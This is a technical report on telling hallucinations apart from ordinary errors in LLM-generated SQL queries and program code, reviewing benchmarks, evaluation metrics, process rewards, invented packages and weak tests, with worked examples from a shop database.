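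*SQLMorph* (2026) proposes partial credit based on the cells in the result table. Execution precision is the share of generated cells that are correct, and execution recall is the share of reference cells that the query returns. If the manager asks for customers in France and the query returns their names and countries, two of the four cells are correct and no name is missing, so precision is 50% and recall is 100%. If the manager asks for order amounts of at least 50 and the query uses `> 50`, precision is 100% and recall is 67%. Both queries get 0 under execution accuracy, but here their scores differ. Extra rows can also lower precision without affecting recall, so someone still has to look at the query to tell them from extra columns.

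The model should not have displayed the height column, but this doesn't seem to be a hallucination, because the column exists in the schema and answering the question requires ranking the players by height. An extra column may be harmless to a person reading the result, but it can break a program that expects one column, and it could be serious if it holds salaries or medical details. An evaluator can record all of these cases as format errors.

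Whether extra columns count as hallucinations affects comparisons between models. If they do count, a developer could greatly reduce a model's hallucination rate by telling the model to return only what the user asked for, even if it kept inventing filter values just as often.

### Explaining a failure before labelling it

Shen and colleagues studied four text-to-SQL systems that prompt GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and sorted the failures by hand. They put 1,905 of the 12,340 generated queries (15.4%) in a class called "Not an Error", for failures where the comparison was unreliable. Wrong reference queries caused 52.1% of these, and most of the rest came from questions that didn't specify the output clearly. Some of the 1,905 queries may still be wrong, because a generated query and its reference can both be wrong.

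The class is larger as a share of failures, covering up to 844 of the 2,460 failing queries, or about a third, for the three systems that used GPT-3.5 on BIRD. The share also grows as models improve. When one of these systems, MAC-SQL, switched to GPT-4o, its real mistakes fell from 786 to 448, while its "Not an Error" cases rose from 266 to 296.

Most of the real mistakes don't look like hallucinations either. The team recorded 2,620 of them on BIRD. Four of their categories roughly fit the definition used here:

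| Mistake | Number |
|---|---|
| Invented function, table or column | 60 |
| Column attributed to the wrong table | 144 |
| Filter on a value the column can't contain | 233 |
| Comparison of unrelated columns | 94 |

Together these make up about 20%. The true share could be higher or lower because the team couldn't classify another 920 mistakes, and because some of the impossible filter values came from choosing a real but wrong column.

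Even a clear hallucination may not be caused entirely by the model. CHESS accounted for 58 of the 94 comparisons of unrelated columns. The researchers traced this to a bug that removed foreign keys from the prompt, so the model lacked the information needed to join the tables.

An evaluator should therefore check the reference, the question and the comparison rule before labelling a failure, and call it a hallucination only if unsupported content in the query caused it. *ROSE* (2026) assigns part of this check to an LLM judge, which must indicate whether a disagreement comes from an ambiguous question or schema and whether the reference is correct.

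A single failure can have several possible explanations. One BIRD question asks who had the slowest third lap among drivers in the French Grand Prix. There have been many French Grands Prix, and the question doesn't say whether to consider one or all of them. The reference query sorts the lap times as text, which would rank an 11-minute lap as faster than a 2-minute one, although no lap in the original data exposes this error. The query also returns the driver's ID number, so a model that finds the same driver but returns the name will fail, even though the question asks "who".

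## Hallucinations that appear before the final query

Qu and colleagues give a second reason for separating hallucinations from errors, besides the redundant join that leaves the result unchanged. They argue that hallucinations are visible sooner:

1. People typically detect errors only after the final query has run.
2. People can observe and reduce hallucinations before that, during schema linking or logical synthesis.
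3. Hallucinations and errors therefore differ in when someone can catch them.

The argument depends on what "error" means. If it means a bad result, called a failure so far, the first statement is true almost by definition, because nobody can see a wrong result before the query returns it. But then the argument shows only that causes come before effects, since a wrong boundary comes before its wrong result just as an invented column does. If "error" means a mistake in the query, such as `> 50` for "at least 50", the conclusion is more interesting, but it holds only if such mistakes stay hidden until the query runs.

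### A draft query, then a plan

Qu and colleagues based their text-to-SQL method, TA-SQL (short for "task alignment"), on the theory that models hallucinate more on unfamiliar tasks. TA-SQL turns each stage into a task that was common in the model's training data. That data contains little schema linking but a great deal of SQL, so TA-SQL has the model do its schema linking by writing a query.

Suppose the shop's manager asks which customers in France have placed an order above 60. TA-SQL would handle the question like this:

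1. The model writes a short description of each column, based on the database's documentation.
2. It writes a draft query. The system doesn't use this query to answer the question, but only extracts the schema items in it, such as `customers.name`, `customers.country` and `orders.amount`.
3. The model receives these items in place of the full schema. It writes a step-by-step plan that resembles code for pandas, a Python library for data analysis:

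```
df1 = df.where(element = customers.country, filter = 'France')
df2 = df1.where(element = orders.amount, filter = '> 60')
res = df2.select(customers.name)
```

4. The model turns the plan into the final SQL query.

A person could look for hallucinations in TA-SQL's extracted items, where an unneeded table might show up, and in its plan, where a filter on `'FR'` might show up. TA-SQL is designed to make hallucinations less likely, but the paper doesn't describe a check for them at either point.

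The plan also can't reveal invented join conditions, because the model is instructed to leave joins out of it. Such conditions can appear only in the draft or the final query. This is a problem for the timing argument, because Qu and colleagues treat join redundancy as a hallucination of the logical synthesis stage.

The table shows how TA-SQL affected GPT-4's execution accuracy on BIRD's development questions in 2024, and how removing each stage changed the result.

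| Questions | GPT-4 alone | TA-SQL | TA-SQL without schema linking | TA-SQL without logical synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54.35% | 63.14% | 58.35% | 61.59% |
| Moderate | 34.64% | 48.60% | 37.92% | 39.57% |
| Challenging | 31.70% | 36.11% | 32.04% | 32.64% |
| All | 46.35% | 56.19% | 49.77% | 52.41% |

Both stages helped, most of all on questions of moderate difficulty. GPT-4 gained 11 points on Spider and 19.68 on BIRD's development questions when it didn't get BIRD's hints. The gains with the hints were smaller. GPT-4 gained 4.25 points on BIRD's test set, and on the development questions GPT-4 Turbo gained 2.29 and the open model CodeLlama gained 0.84.

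We can learn little from these figures about when anyone could have caught a hallucination. Qu and colleagues also point out that TA-SQL did as well as or better than methods that correct queries after writing them. It beat DIN-SQL, which has the model revise its own query, by 5.5 points on the development questions, but the methods differ in other ways too. Both of TA-SQL's main prompts tell the model to return only what the question asks for. Unrequested columns were the most common hallucination in the study, and they fail BIRD's check. This instruction may therefore explain part of the gain, but the team didn't test it separately.

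The paper's chart of reductions by category is more direct evidence because it covers the content of the queries, not just their results. It doesn't show at which stage TA-SQL prevented each hallucination, though, and the categories include some ordinary errors. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what percentage of customers used euros on a certain day. GPT-4 divided by the number of customers in the whole database instead of the number of transactions that day. Qu and colleagues call this a hallucination, but the tables and columns are real and the query is an attempt at the right calculation, so it is better described as an error. TA-SQL's plan used the right denominator, so the method prevented an ordinary error before the final query was written.

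### From simpler questions to the full one

*Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* approaches timing differently. The researchers took 500 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev and split each reference query into simpler queries that still run. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a question for each one. This produced 1,384 steps, or nearly three per original question. For the shop, a sequence might look like this:

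| Step | Question | Unsupported content in the model's query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What are the customers' names? | None |
| 2 | Which customers are in France? | `country = 'FR'` |
| 3 | Which customers in France have an order above 60? | `country = 'FR'` and an unneeded `GROUP BY` |

The researchers call a hallucination "recurrent" if the same category occurs in an earlier step and in the last one, as with `'FR'`, and "emergent" if the category occurs only in the last step, as with `GROUP BY`. They tested five older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini, and assigned the categories with fixed rules that compare each query with the schema and the reference.

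For most categories, a hallucination was more likely in the last step if the same category had already occurred in an earlier step. The exception was clause abuse (adding clauses, such as `GROUP BY`, that the reference lacks), which was comparatively likely to appear for the first time in the last step. The researchers suggest that the full query may offer more opportunities to add clauses, but they didn't test this.

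Most final hallucinations can be new even when the recurrence rate is high. Suppose 10 of 100 sequences contain an early hallucination, and 6 of those 10 also have one at the end. Of the other 90, 9 have one only at the end. The chance of a final hallucination is 60% after an early one and 10% otherwise, but 9 of the 15 final hallucinations occur in sequences with no early one.

In a second version of the experiment, the models could see their earlier questions and answers. This raised recurrence and lowered emergence for most combinations of model and category, although some differences were close to zero. Copying from earlier answers could explain the rise in recurrence. In the first version, the models had no earlier answers to copy, so the same feature of the question or schema may have misled them twice. Average execution accuracy hardly changed, at 38.28% without the history and 37.56%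 with it.

The labels record categories of mistakes instead of individual mistakes, so an invented column in step 1 and a different invented column in step 3 count as one recurrent hallucination. No person checked the labels or whether GPT-4o-mini's questions match their queries.

The main problem for the timing argument is that the steps are separate questions, each with its own finished query, rather than stages in writing a single query. The study suggests that a model's mistakes on simple questions help predict its mistakes on harder ones, but not that anyone could have seen the mistakes in a harder query while the model was writing it.

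### Rewarding the steps as well as the result

In reinforcement learning for text-to-SQL, the reward usually depends only on the final result. Some developers now use process rewards, which also depend on the model's intermediate steps.

Zhu, Choi and colleagues added process rewards to ReViSQL because their model was ignoring BIRD's hints. One hint defines "sodium-free" recipes as those with a sodium value of 0, but the model filtered on values below 5. That threshold may come from US food labelling rules, which allow the term for less than 5 milligrams per serving. The team examined 33 failures by hand and found that 8 came from ignoring a hint.

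They then required the model to turn each hint into a query condition before writing the query, and to check the query against each hint just before answering. Each rule the model broke reduced its reward by 0.1. With this change, ignored hints explained only 1 of 23 failures.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. The team labelled the failures itself, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the drop could be due to chance. The benchmark results don't isolate the effect either, because the gains of 2.8 and 3.8 points on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev came from process rewards combined with the penalty for failing an equivalence check.

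The sodium filter uses a real column and addresses the right condition, so it is closer to an error than to a hallucination. The model can still fix the filter during its written checks, before it submits the query.

In *CAPER*, Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026) score each clause separately. They made training data by damaging parts of correct queries, and by replacing clauses in failed queries with clauses from the reference query. The trained model scores a clause using the question, the schema and the clauses so far. It could therefore give `WHERE amount > 50` a low score for a question about orders of at least 50, before the rest of the query exists. On failures kept out of the training data, it ranked the responsible clause first 84.53% of the time. The training labels depend on reference queries, so a valid but unusual clause may sometimes be marked as the error.

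Process rewards matter most for content that doesn't affect the result. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, define a reward's sensitivity to a type of mistake as the difference between the average reward $R$ for queries with the mistake ($\sigma_e = 1$) and for those without it ($\sigma_e = 0$):

$$\mathrm{RES}(R, e) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \sigma_e = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \sigma_e = 0]\,\right|$$

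If the sensitivity is zero, training has no systematic tendency to remove the mistake. When the reward depends only on results, this applies to a redundant join that never changes the result. In the team's simulation, 20% of queries still had such a join after 2,000 training steps, while wrong filters had fallen to 0.4%. In another version, where some bad joins changed the result, bad joins declined faster when the reward also included checks on the query itself. The simulation used two adjustable probabilities instead of a language model, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

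Nair and colleagues' opening example also shows that a harmful join can easily look harmless. A query joins the student table to the enrolment and course tables, counts the female students, and returns the right number. Unless it counts distinct students, the count is correct only if every student has exactly one enrolment.

This research supports part of Qu and colleagues' position, since running a query can't expose a join that never changes its result. But someone inspecting the query can find that join just as well in the finished version as in a draft, so the important difference is between inspecting a query and running it.

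### Errors caught early and hallucinations caught late

Several tools catch ordinary errors while the model is still writing a query, and one of them, PICARD, also catches hallucinations at that stage. A language model produces a query in small pieces called tokens, and PICARD (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) is a parser that rejects tokens that can't continue a valid query. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) gives two examples of what PICARD filters out: `count ()` with nothing in the brackets, which the paper classes as a syntax error, and `vocal`, a hallucinated table that the database doesn't have.

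Parsers can enforce other rules too. *T5QL* (2022) allows only columns from the tables in the query's `FROM` clause, and proposes a type check that would stop the model from comparing a text column with the number 10. More recently, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that enforcing SQL's grammar raised execution accuracy on Spider for every model tested.

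A wrong choice between real tables is harder to catch because the query is still valid. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, look for it during schema linking. Their linking model's confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong, so they trained small classifiers on its internal activations to predict the token where its list of tables first goes wrong. More than 90% of the wrong lists went wrong at only one or two points, and the model produced the right list once someone corrected those. When the classifiers flag a token, the system can stop or ask the user. The team calls these mistakes errors, and most of them probably are errors rather than hallucinations, because the method restricts the model to tokens from the schema's own table names.

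Hallucinations are often detected late. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, 97.6% of the queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote without schema information referred to something that didn't exist in the database, and Oracle rejected them only when they ran. An added check against the schema could have caught them sooner.

### Hallucinations that never reach the final query

An early hallucination may also be corrected before the final query. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a query from 15 operations, such as loading a table or filtering its rows. Software checks each operation before turning it into SQL. If the agent refers to an invented column, `customers.nation`, it gets an "unknown column" message and can use `country` on its next turn. The software also rejects references to a real column that an earlier operation has removed, but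 these are ordinary errors, not hallucinations.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this agent scored 84.5% on a corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, compared with 78.5% for a single attempt at writing SQL. An LLM judge graded both. On 934 questions about hospital records, just letting the model try queries and see the results raised accuracy from 45.9% to 72.2%. The team attributes this mainly to the model checking how the database stores values, such as drug names in lower case. Such a check would let a model replace `'FR'` with `'France'` before it answers.

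Unneeded tables often disappear before the final query too, and including them early can be sensible. In *The Death of Schema Linking?*, Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) gave models the full schema, where on average 94.62% of the columns were irrelevant. Strong models of the time, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better with the full schema than with any of the four linking methods tested. The strictest method reduced the share of irrelevant columns to 9.79%, but it kept every necessary column for only 77.44% of questions. *AutoLink* (2025) encourages its linking agent to add schema items frequently so that it doesn't miss any. An unneeded table at this stage is usually a precaution, so counting it as a hallucination would penalise a system for being careful.

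Some systems have no separate linking stage to check for hallucinations. Maamari and colleagues skip linking when the schema fits in the model's input. ReViSQL's model can run exploratory queries over up to five turns before it answers. *FlexSQL* (2026) lets its agent explore the database throughout and go back to change its plan, so the agent may still be choosing tables after it has started on the query's logic.

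Some recent systems still use the two-stage design. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) extracts schema items from a draft query, much as TA-SQL does, and combines this with two other linking methods. *DualSQL* (2026) has a separate linking agent that looks at sample data before it chooses tables. Lu and colleagues also accept that databases with thousands of tables still need a step that narrows down the schema.

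This variety is a problem for a definition based on timing. Suppose one model writes `WHERE nation = 'France'` in a single attempt, and a two-stage system writes the same query after listing `nation` among its schema items. A person could have noticed the invented column before the final query only in the two-stage system. If a mistake had to be visible that early to count as a hallucination, the same column would be a hallucination in one system and an error in the other.

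### What timing is useful for

How early someone can catch a mistake depends on the available checks, and this doesn't line up with the kind of mistake:

| Mistake | Kind | Earliest practical check |
|---|---|---|
| `WHERE amount > ORDER BY name` | Error | A parser, while the model writes |
| `WHERE nation = 'France'` | Hallucination | A schema check, while the model writes |
| `WHERE name > 10` | Error | A type check, while the model writes |
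| `WHERE country = 'FR'` | Hallucination | A search of the stored values, once the model has chosen one |
| `WHERE amount > 50` for "at least 50" | Error | A comparison with the question, once the clause is complete |
| `SELECT amount AS amount_eur` | Hallucination | A comparison with the question and schema, once the clause is complete |

The definition of a hallucination therefore shouldn't depend on when it appears, but it is useful to record the timing separately. A developer who knows that most invented columns first appear during schema linking can check for them at that stage, but needs to check the finished query for unneeded clauses if those appear only at the end.

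For systems that work in several steps, it makes sense to count hallucinations in the final query separately from those in earlier steps. A user who receives only the final query may never be affected by an invented column that the agent has already corrected. But an earlier hallucination can also make the final answer wrong without appearing in it. For example, an agent might explore the shop database with `country = 'FR'`, find no rows and wrongly conclude that the shop has no French customers.

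## The same distinction in general program code

The same mistakes occur in Python, Java and other general-purpose languages, but programs give a model more ways to hallucinate than queries do. A program can import packages, which are collections of code that other people have published, and a model can invent one, which usually makes the program fail at once. Generated programs also tend to come with comments and explanations. Tests don't check these, and a false comment never makes a program fail.

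### Invented packages and false comments

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, had six models write code for 2,794 tasks in Rust, a language whose packages are called crates. Of the 48,494 crate references they extracted, 22.23% matched no real crate. The rate ranged from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus. A reference to a missing crate normally stops a Rust program from building.

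Nearly half of these references (45.47%) named real parts of a library as if each were a separate crate, such as `thread`, which belongs to Rust's standard library. Someone debugging the code could keep the library and correct the path, so this report counts them as errors rather than hallucinations. Some of the others may be false alarms, because the team compared names with a list instead of compiling the code. The ten most common names include `trefcell` and `thashset`, which look like the standard types `RefCell` and `HashSet` with a stray "t" in front.

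Importing an invented package does not always fail. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone publishes malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, so the import works and the program may even pass its tests. An invented name can also match a real package by chance. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope, but the real `pywfm` is an unrelated machine learning tool.

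For an example of a false comment, suppose the shop's developer asks for a function that returns the two largest order amounts without changing the list it receives. A model writes:

```python
def top_two(amounts):
    """Return the two largest amounts. Does not change the list."""
    amounts.sort(reverse=True)
    return amounts[:2]
```

The text in triple quotes is a docstring, a comment that describes the function. A test that calls `top_two([50, 70, 20, 90])` and expects `[90, 70]` passes. But `sort` rearranges the caller's list, which becomes 90, 70, 50, 20. If the program keeps the order numbers 10, 11, 12 and 13 in a separate list, it will match order 10 with an amount of 90 instead of 50. `sorted(amounts, reverse=True)` would avoid this by sorting a copy.

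The table compares three versions of the function. The last one sorts a copy, but a comment states that it takes the same time however many orders there are.

| Version | Test of the returned amounts | Test that the list is unchanged | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sort`, no docstring | Pass | Fail | Error |
| `sort`, with the docstring above | Pass | Fail | Error and a false claim |
| `sorted`, with the comment about time | Pass | Pass | False claim only |

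The comment about time is false because a function has to look at every amount to find the largest, so longer lists take longer. Testing the function's output cannot show that the comment is false.

The middle version is harder to classify. Dasu and colleagues list code that ignores a stated constraint "while claiming to satisfy it" among their examples of hallucination. But their perfect-debugger test suggests that this version is not a hallucination, because changing one line would make the docstring true. An evaluator could reasonably record both an error in the sorting and a hallucination in the docstring, since nothing supports the docstring's description of the code.

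### Requests that no program can satisfy

When a program fails a test on an ordinary task, the failure alone doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or invented something. Dasu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for things that don't exist or can't be done.

One of their requests is for code that counts exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. Suppose the items are the shop's customers, and a program's memory ends up in the same state after orders from Ana and Ben as after orders from Ana and Chi. If Ben then places another order, the right count is still 2 in the first case but 3 in the second. The program can't tell the cases apart, so it must get one of them wrong. To be always right, it needs a different memory state for every possible set of customers. With $n$ possible customers there are $2^n$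 sets, so the memory must hold at least

$$\log_2 2^n = n \text{ bits}$$

and this grows with the number of customers.

A model could respond with a program that stores every customer's number. The program would return 3 for the shop's four orders and pass a simple test. But the claim that it meets the request would be false, and no debugging could make that claim true. Any supposed solution to a request like this therefore contains a hallucination, while a grounded response points out the problem.

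The team wrote 270 requests by hand, covering six programming languages, and noted for each why it was impossible or what would count as inventing something. They also made 91 controls by changing a request just enough to make it solvable, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one. The controls made it possible to detect a model that refused everything. The team collected one response to each request from each of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters.

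Claude Opus 4.6 classified each of the 6,137 responses as a hallucination, a refusal or correct, using the note as a guide. One researcher also labelled 138 responses, and the judge agreed with 94% of those labels ($\kappa = 0.91$). This figure may be slightly high, because the researcher reconsidered every disagreement before finalising the labels.

Of the responses to the 270 requests, 54% were hallucinations, 31% were refusals and 15% were grounded answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, a model from 2023. The models refused only one of the 1,547 solvable requests, so excessive caution was not a problem.

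The next table shows the results by type of request. The paper gives the hallucination rates for the three trick groups by model size, and the table averages them over all 17 models. The last two columns show shares of each group's hallucinations.

| Type of request | Hallucination rate | Would fail on install, import or call | Would run, with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 52% | 4% | 80% |
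| Invented packages and features | 72% | 77% | 18% |
| Typos, misplaced libraries and open tasks | 17% | 78% | 12% |
| Solvable controls | 5% | 73% | 11% |

Of the hallucinations, 47% would fail because they install, import or call something that doesn't exist. Another 43% would run, and their only error is in a name, a comment or the explanation. The rest contained no code or wouldn't parse.

When asked for the invented JavaScript package `dotenv-vault-lite`, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip for it. For other invented packages, the models sometimes wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it, so checking the imports against a list of real packages would find nothing wrong.

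For theoretical impossibilities, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For invented packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The larger models probably improved less there because hardly anyone writes about packages that don't exist, whereas textbooks explain why certain algorithms are impossible.

The 54% depends on some debatable choices. Many requests in the third group, such as variants of classic problems for which the textbook solution is wrong, have a good answer. A model that gives the textbook solution may have made an ordinary error. Leaving out the whole group would raise the hallucination rate to just over 60%. On the other hand, the judge counted responses as hallucinations if they warned that the task might be impossible and then included the code anyway. These responses account for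 about 10 of the 54 percentage points and are less likely to mislead a user than a confident answer.

### From impossible requests to ordinary ones

The experiment shows how models respond to a false premise, but not how often they hallucinate in everyday programming, because the requests are deliberate traps. The hallucination rate also varied a lot with the wording of the request. It was 64% when the request was for an example for internal documentation and 43% when the user said they were learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so part of that gap may come from the tasks themselves.

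The split between 47% and 43% doesn't carry over either, because it depends on the mix of requests. On the solvable controls, the judge found 70 hallucinations in 1,547 responses, and only about eight of them (0.5% of the responses) were false claims attached to code that would run. Most of the others installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

The controls also can't show whether errors are more common than hallucinations. Dasu and colleagues' taxonomy has a separate label for grounded but buggy code. However, the judge couldn't choose that label, and the paper doesn't report running the code against tests.

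In many of the traps, the user supplies the false name. Accepting `dotenv-vault-lite` from the user is different from inventing a package unprompted, although the model does invent the options it documents for that package. The two tendencies seem related, since models that hallucinated more on the traps also hallucinated more on the controls (a correlation of 0.64). The study didn't include closed frontier models, which may behave differently.

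*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about solvable tasks. Annotators read 3,120 programs that five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote for two benchmarks. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems, and CoderEval uses functions from real Python and Java projects. The paper defines a hallucination as an explicit conflict between the code and the requirements, the surrounding code or real-world knowledge. This definition excludes syntax errors, faulty reasoning and incomplete solutions.

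| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 1,087 | 899 |
| Hallucination | 71 | 1,063 |

By this definition, 46% of the failing programs contained no hallucination, while 6% of the passing programs contained one. The 6% may be too low because the annotators could see the test results and may have looked less closely at programs that passed.

Liu and colleagues also define hallucination more broadly than this report does. In one example, the requirements for a number sequence give its second value as 3, but the code sets it to 1. They call this a hallucination because it directly contradicts the request. Under this report's definition, whether it counts as one is as debatable as in the earlier example, where the query used a limit of 50 although the question asked about orders above 60.

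### Definitions based on test results or conflicts

Under an earlier definition, code that passes its tests can't count as a hallucination. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) defines code hallucinations as plausible code that doesn't run as expected or doesn't meet the requirements. Its algorithm runs each program on a set of test cases and records a hallucination if the program crashes or gives the wrong output. It also records output that is gibberish or repeats itself endlessly. The paper treats code errors, defined as problems that stop a program from running, as one kind of hallucination.

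In the terms used here, the algorithm mostly counts failures, so its count depends on the tests as well as the code. It counts no hallucination in `top_two` when the only test checks the returned amounts, but it counts one when a second test checks that the list is unchanged. It never counts the false comment about running time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, sort hallucinations by what the code conflicts with. They studied six older models on the 230 Python tasks in CoderEval, where a function often depends on other parts of a project:

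| Conflict with | Share of hallucinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task's requirements | 43.53% | The code ignores the time zone it should use |
| Factual knowledge | 31.91% | The code passes `year` to a Python time function that has no such parameter |
| The project | 24.56% | The code calls `generate_default_schema()`, which the project doesn't define |

The invented parameter and function are hallucinations under almost any definition, but ignoring the time zone is an omission. The requirements category also includes violations of unstated expectations, such as security. In one example, the model reads a settings file with `yaml.load` instead of the safer `yaml.safe_load`. A malicious file could exploit this, but both functions are real, so it is an error in the terms used here.

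More recent definitions focus on whether the code has any basis. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) defines hallucination as plausible output that relies on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements". However, its categories still include violations of functional requirements, so a wrong boundary could count as a hallucination. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) uses a narrower definition that covers conflicts with existing libraries or with context from the user but excludes syntax errors, which it compares to grammar mistakes.

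### Redundant code that passes its tests

Redundant code raises the same question as a redundant join. Liu and colleagues have a category called "useless statements" for code that never runs or has no effect on the output. In one example, a loop goes through the positions in a list, and a condition inside it checks for a position beyond the end, so the code under the condition never runs. They call this a hallucination, whether or not it does any harm, because the condition conflicts with the loop.

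The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats unnecessary code as a type of hallucination. It puts such code under "code smell", a programmers' term for signs of poor quality. Zhang and colleagues also have a code smell category, but their examples are overly complex functions and too many global variables.

| Source | Is redundant code that passes its tests a hallucination? |
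|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | No, because no test fails |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, as a useless statement |
| Zhang and colleagues | Possibly, as a code smell |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, as a code smell |
| Dasu and colleagues | Not unless it refers to something that doesn't exist or comes with a false claim |

Liu and colleagues' percentages imply that their sample contained about 80 useless statements, only eight of them in programs that passed. These statements didn't change the output, so they probably didn't cause the other programs to fail. They may instead be a sign that the model was confused, which would fit the finding that failing SQL queries are more likely than passing ones to join an unneeded table.

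A line that never runs can also hide a real hallucination. Suppose `orders` is a Python list and a model writes this:

```python
def total_spent(customer_id):
    matches = [o for o in orders if o.customer_id == customer_id]
    if matches is None:
        return orders.quick_sum(customer_id)
    return sum(o.amount for o in matches)
```

Python lists have no `quick_sum` method. But `matches` is always a list, even when it is empty, so the condition is never true. Python looks for the method only when it reaches the line that calls it, so the function returns the right total for every customer and no test can expose the invented method. SQL is stricter, because a database normally checks all the names in a query before running it.

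Without the invented method, the condition would be better described as redundant than as a hallucination, as with harmless joins. A reviewer would still be right to ask for the condition to be removed.

### Patches that pass weak tests

A program can also pass its tests and be wrong without containing a hallucination, much as a wrong query can match the reference by coincidence. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The password must be text, so the reference solution converts it with `str()`. The original test only tries a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The patch shown in the paper contains an error rather than a hallucination, because everything in it is real and the fix only adds `str()`.

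To find such cases, Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for code that the original tests didn't reach. They also had it write wrong patches that passed the original tests, and then tests to reject those patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches from the leaderboard's top 30 agents that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it to fifth place.

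The new tests could also reject some valid patches, because the language model could see the reference solution when it wrote them. The team tried to prevent this by rewriting tests that depended on details of that solution. These judgments are hard even for human reviewers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that in another audit, PatchDiff, 260 of 877 passing patches seemed to behave differently from the reference. Reviewers checked 77 of those by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but were uncertain about the other 51.

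Better tests can't show whether a patch is good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organization METR asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

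The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

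The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after feedback, so the result doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Newer models may also do better.

The maintainers' reasons for rejection included bugs, damage to other parts of the project and poor code quality, such as verbose code, but hallucination wasn't one of the options. A false comment might have been counted as poor code quality, but so would a badly chosen variable name, so we can't tell how many of the rejected patches contained anything invented.

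Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, not to define what every valid solution must do. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example in which the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests import a function with a specific name that a valid solution doesn't need, so many correct patches fail with an import error. An invented package produces the same kind of error, but here the missing name comes from the tests and the model has invented nothing.

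## Checks that examine the query instead of its result

Checking the query's text can in principle reveal unsupported content even when the result is right. The simplest check looks up each column name in the schema. Others compare the query with a reference query or combine many warning signs. Some tools reword the question and test whether the answer changes as it should. This requires no reference query but still depends mostly on results.

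### Looking up names in the schema

Mishra and colleagues measure the share of a query's column references that don't exist. Their Hallucination Index covers references written as an alias, a dot and a column. In `c.name`, for example, the alias `c` stands for the `customers` table. For a query $S$ and a stored copy $\mathcal{C}$ of the schema,

$$\mathrm{Hidx}(S, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{|\{(a, c) \in R(S) : c \notin \mathcal{C}_{t(a)}\}|}{|R(S)|}$$

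Here $R(S)$ is the set of distinct references, each with an alias $a$ and a column $c$. The alias stands for the table $t(a)$, and $\mathcal{C}_{t(a)}$ is the list of that table's columns.

Suppose the shop's manager asks which customers in France have placed orders, and a model generates this:

```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.nation = 'France';
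```

The four references are `c.name`, `o.customer_id`, `c.id` and `c.nation`. Only `c.nation` doesn't exist, so the index is 1/4, or 0.25. The exact value matters less than whether it is above zero, because a query with one invented column among twenty references scores only 0.05 but won't run either.

The query for order amounts with a harmless redundant join has three references:

```sql
SELECT o.amount
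FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.id;
```

All three exist, so the index is 0. The index covers only column names, so it would also be 0 if the query joined the tables on the invented condition `o.order_id = c.id` or filtered on `c.country = 'FR'`.

The program that computes the index can miss invented columns too. It skips references that it can't assign to a table, such as those to the result of a subquery, and it doesn't look for columns written without an alias. It could also flag a real column that was added after the server started, because it loads the schema only at startup.

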